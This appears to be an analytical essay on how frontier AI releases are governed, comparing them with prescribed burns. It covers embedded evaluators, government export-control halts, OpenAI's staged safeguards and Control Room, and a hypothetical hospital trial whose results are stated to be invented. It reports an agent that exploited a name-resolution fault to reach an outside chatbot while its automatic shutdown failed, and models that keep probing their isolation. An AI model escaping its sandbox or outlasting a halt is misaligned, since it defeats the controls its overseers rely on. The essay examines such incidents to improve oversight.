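The second burn boss and the manager who approve a burn usually work for the same agency as the crew. Similarly, at OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Such internal checks are better at catching carelessness than at catching a mistaken assumption that everyone in the organisation shares.

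In November OpenAI invited four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. Outside evaluators may find problems that staff have missed, but the companies' leaders still decide whether to release a model.

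The US government has used more power over AI releases than its formal role gives it. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that the order gave the government no mechanism to stop a release.

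Anthropic had already let outsiders test the two models it launched that month, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Quartz reports that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other organisations spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round the safeguards. Days after the launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models, and customers did not regain access until 1 July. So the government could stop a release after all, but it did so without a published limit that Anthropic could have checked beforehand. The Financial Times quotes Toner as calling export controls very poorly suited to the purpose, because they kept the models from allied governments that could have used them for cyber defence.

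Both companies say they want binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. The law would also stop companies from training or releasing models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and wants public standards and independent checks instead. Until Congress passes such a law, an outside body can refuse a release only by improvising, as the Commerce Department did.

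### Trial, halt and patrol

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's progress into three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. Before a model moves to the next stage, the company reviews both the model and its safeguards. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it can't yet count on alignment to prevent harm. Once staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so OpenAI has to depend more on the model behaving well.

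Use by staff works like a test fire, and it has exposed real problems. OpenAI paused internal use of one long-running model after incidents in which each action looked acceptable but the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. It rebuilt the safeguards to examine sequences of actions and turned the incidents into tests. But an AI company's staff include few frightened patients and presumably nobody running a fraud, so they are not typical users, much as the thin fuel under the Las Dispensas test fire was not typical of the site.

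Developers also need to test their methods for stopping a model. Fortune (2026) reports that by early September OpenAI had tools meant to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolved the alert in that time. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task exploited a fault in the system that matches internet names to addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

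OpenAI now has a central halt system called the Control Room, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function. For frontier research, output also stops if the Control Room fails. The company's strongest models continually try to break through the isolation.

These are large improvements, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor gives the order. If detection took as long as it did in September, an agent would still have about a quarter of an hour to act. A realistic drill would give the staff on duty no warning and measure the time from the first forbidden action to the last output.

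After release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse across many accounts. This is a kind of patrol, but it covers only OpenAI's own service. It might reveal a customer planning a cyberattack, but not a clinic whose doctors have become worse at finding tumours without AI.

OpenAI says it investigates failed safeguards whether or not they caused harm, and discloses them where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, but the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. The Forest Service has to review every burn it declares a wildfire, so it is less able than OpenAI to keep an awkward case private. Lehane supports a legal duty to notify any organisation whose protected systems a model breaks into during development or testing. That duty would cover a victim like Hugging Face, but not people harmed indirectly by the same breach.

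### Help and payment for outsiders

Contingency crews at a prescribed burn are there partly to protect its neighbours, whereas an AI developer's response team mainly controls the developer's own systems. If criminals used a new model to attack small hospitals, the developer could block the criminals' accounts, but the hospitals would have to restore their own records. A release plan could name the organisations that would help the hospitals and show that those organisations had enough staff. The Forest Service learnt to make such checks after counting on crews who were 70 miles away.

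Compensation is also less certain than it was in New Mexico, where victims could claim from a public fund. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI laws should not protect them. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability can't ensure safety by itself. Liability also compensates only people who can identify the company and prove its fault, and a pensioner who loses money to a cloned voice may never learn which model produced it.

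A fund that developers pay into before release could reach more of these people. If officials expected a type of voice system to enable 2,000 frauds a year at an average loss of $5,000, its developers would together owe $10 million a year. The charge would make developers account for some of the harm before deciding to release, although the estimate would be rough and a flat charge would treat careful and careless developers alike.

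### Measuring whether exposure works

A developer could meet all eight conditions without making anyone more resilient. Gandhi and colleagues designed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework in 2025 to judge how ready a society is for a particular AI risk, and tried it out on Australia. As Simons and colleagues describe it, the framework covers three things:

- Vulnerability: background conditions that make a society more susceptible to the risk.
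- Coping capacity: the resources and systems it has to absorb a shock, respond and recover in the immediate aftermath.
- Adaptive capacity: longer-term measures that make harm less likely or less severe, including lasting changes to institutions.

Researchers can use the 2026 version, which Simons and colleagues tried out on Microsoft, to assess how one company's decisions affect these capacities. The categories show researchers where to look, but a hospital with an excellent emergency plan may still be unprepared if nobody on the night shift has read it.

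A trial could measure how well hospitals withstand AI-assisted attacks. Suppose researchers randomly assign 300 hospitals to three groups. A comparison group carries on as usual, a drill group rehearses against AI-assisted attacks, and a model group uses a new AI system for six months to find and fix its own weaknesses. At the start and the end, a hired team attacks a copy of each hospital's network with the same methods and AI, without telling staff the date. At the end, the team also attacks with a stronger, unreleased model.

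The trial would also track each capacity. For vulnerability, researchers could count the essential services that stop when the hospital's AI is off. Coping capacity would be the hours staff take to restore patient records, and adaptive capacity the share of planted flaws they fix within 30 days. These are invented results for the main measure, the number of successful break-ins per 100 hospitals:

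| Group | Before | Same attack, six months later | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 67 | 50 | 70 |
| Drills | 67 | 33 | 52 |
| New model | 67 | 30 | 68 |

Break-ins fell by 37 per 100 hospitals in the group with the new model and by 17 per 100 in the comparison group. The estimated effect of the model is therefore 20 fewer break-ins per 100 hospitals, with a margin of error of about 13 either way. A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the effect at 37. With only 30 hospitals in each group, the margin would be about 24, and chance could explain the whole difference.

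In this example, the model group did best against the familiar attack but gained almost nothing against the stronger one, while the drill group kept its advantage. That would suggest working with the weaker model mostly taught hospitals to resist that model. If a real trial showed the opposite, it would be better evidence for early exposure than anything available now.

Even then, the trial would measure only the effect of extra exposure, because the comparison group would also have public chatbots. To measure the effect of a public release, a developer would have to launch first in randomly chosen regions, but determined users elsewhere would still get access.

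### Learning without a full release

Drills can teach some of the same lessons without putting a new model in public hands. North American power companies have rehearsed attacks on the grid every two years since 2011, in an exercise called GridEx. A rehearsal can reveal, before anyone gets hurt, that two teams are using different radio channels, as they were at Las Dispensas. But planners can rehearse only what they have imagined, and people may try less hard when they know nothing is at stake.

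Closed trials of a real model can produce surprises that no planner scripted, but they are poor at finding rare failures. Suppose a fault harms one user in 100,000. In a trial with 1,000 people, there is a 99% chance that nobody encounters it. With 300,000 people, there is a 95% chance that somebody does, and on average it harms three. If a billion people got the model at once, the same fault could harm about 10,000.

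That is a strong argument for widening access in steps and pausing at each one to check for harm, but it applies only to faults that appear quickly. A doctor's loss of skill might take months to show, and a model that behaves well while few people use it might not keep doing so.

Closed trials also concentrate knowledge in a few firms. Those firms learn how to use the system and protect themselves from it, while outsiders have to trust what they publish. Developers could reduce this problem if they chose some testers by lottery from clinics, schools and local councils, paid them for their time and published the failures they found. The trial would then be more like ordinary use, though it would still leave out criminals, who would not volunteer.

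Another option is to give defenders access first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends doing this while defenders still have the advantage, and OpenAI already offers its most capable cybersecurity and biology tools to vetted specialists. The Glasswing results support this approach for software, as long as there are enough staff to make the repairs.

Early access for defenders helps less with fraud or fake videos, which exploit how millions of people behave. The public has to learn from some exposure to these, but that exposure could often be mild. For example, a bank can play its customers a cloned voice and explain the trick without giving everyone the tool that made it.

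### Accepting a risk for other people

People invited to join a drug trial can weigh the risk and refuse. Chatbot users can accept the terms for themselves, but they can't consent for a neighbour whose voice a fraudster later clones. Yet if a release needed the consent of everyone it affected, a single refusal would stop it, and the same rule would prevent prescribed burns and new roads. Societies usually let a public body decide instead, under rules that people can challenge and with some duty to those who lose out.

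A company is badly placed to make that decision alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it. Ortutay reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. Amodei may be sincere, but the company's investors profit from a release while other people bear much of the risk.

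A government decision isn't automatically legitimate either. The Information reported that in early November the US administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. That makes it hard for US voters to approve the terms, and people in other countries have no vote.

Safety may also require agreement between countries. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

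Withholding a model also imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them, such as patients who would have benefited from it or hospitals that later face a stronger system without practice, so the lack of consent can't settle whether to release. It does affect who should decide, and the harder a harm is to undo, the wider the agreement should be. A developer can reasonably decide by itself to launch a reading aid that it could switch off the same day. If a hosted model could help attackers shut down hospitals, a public regulator should decide whether to release it, using published limits and with compensation already arranged. Publishing the weights of such a model would expose every country permanently, and no single government has the authority to accept that risk for the others.
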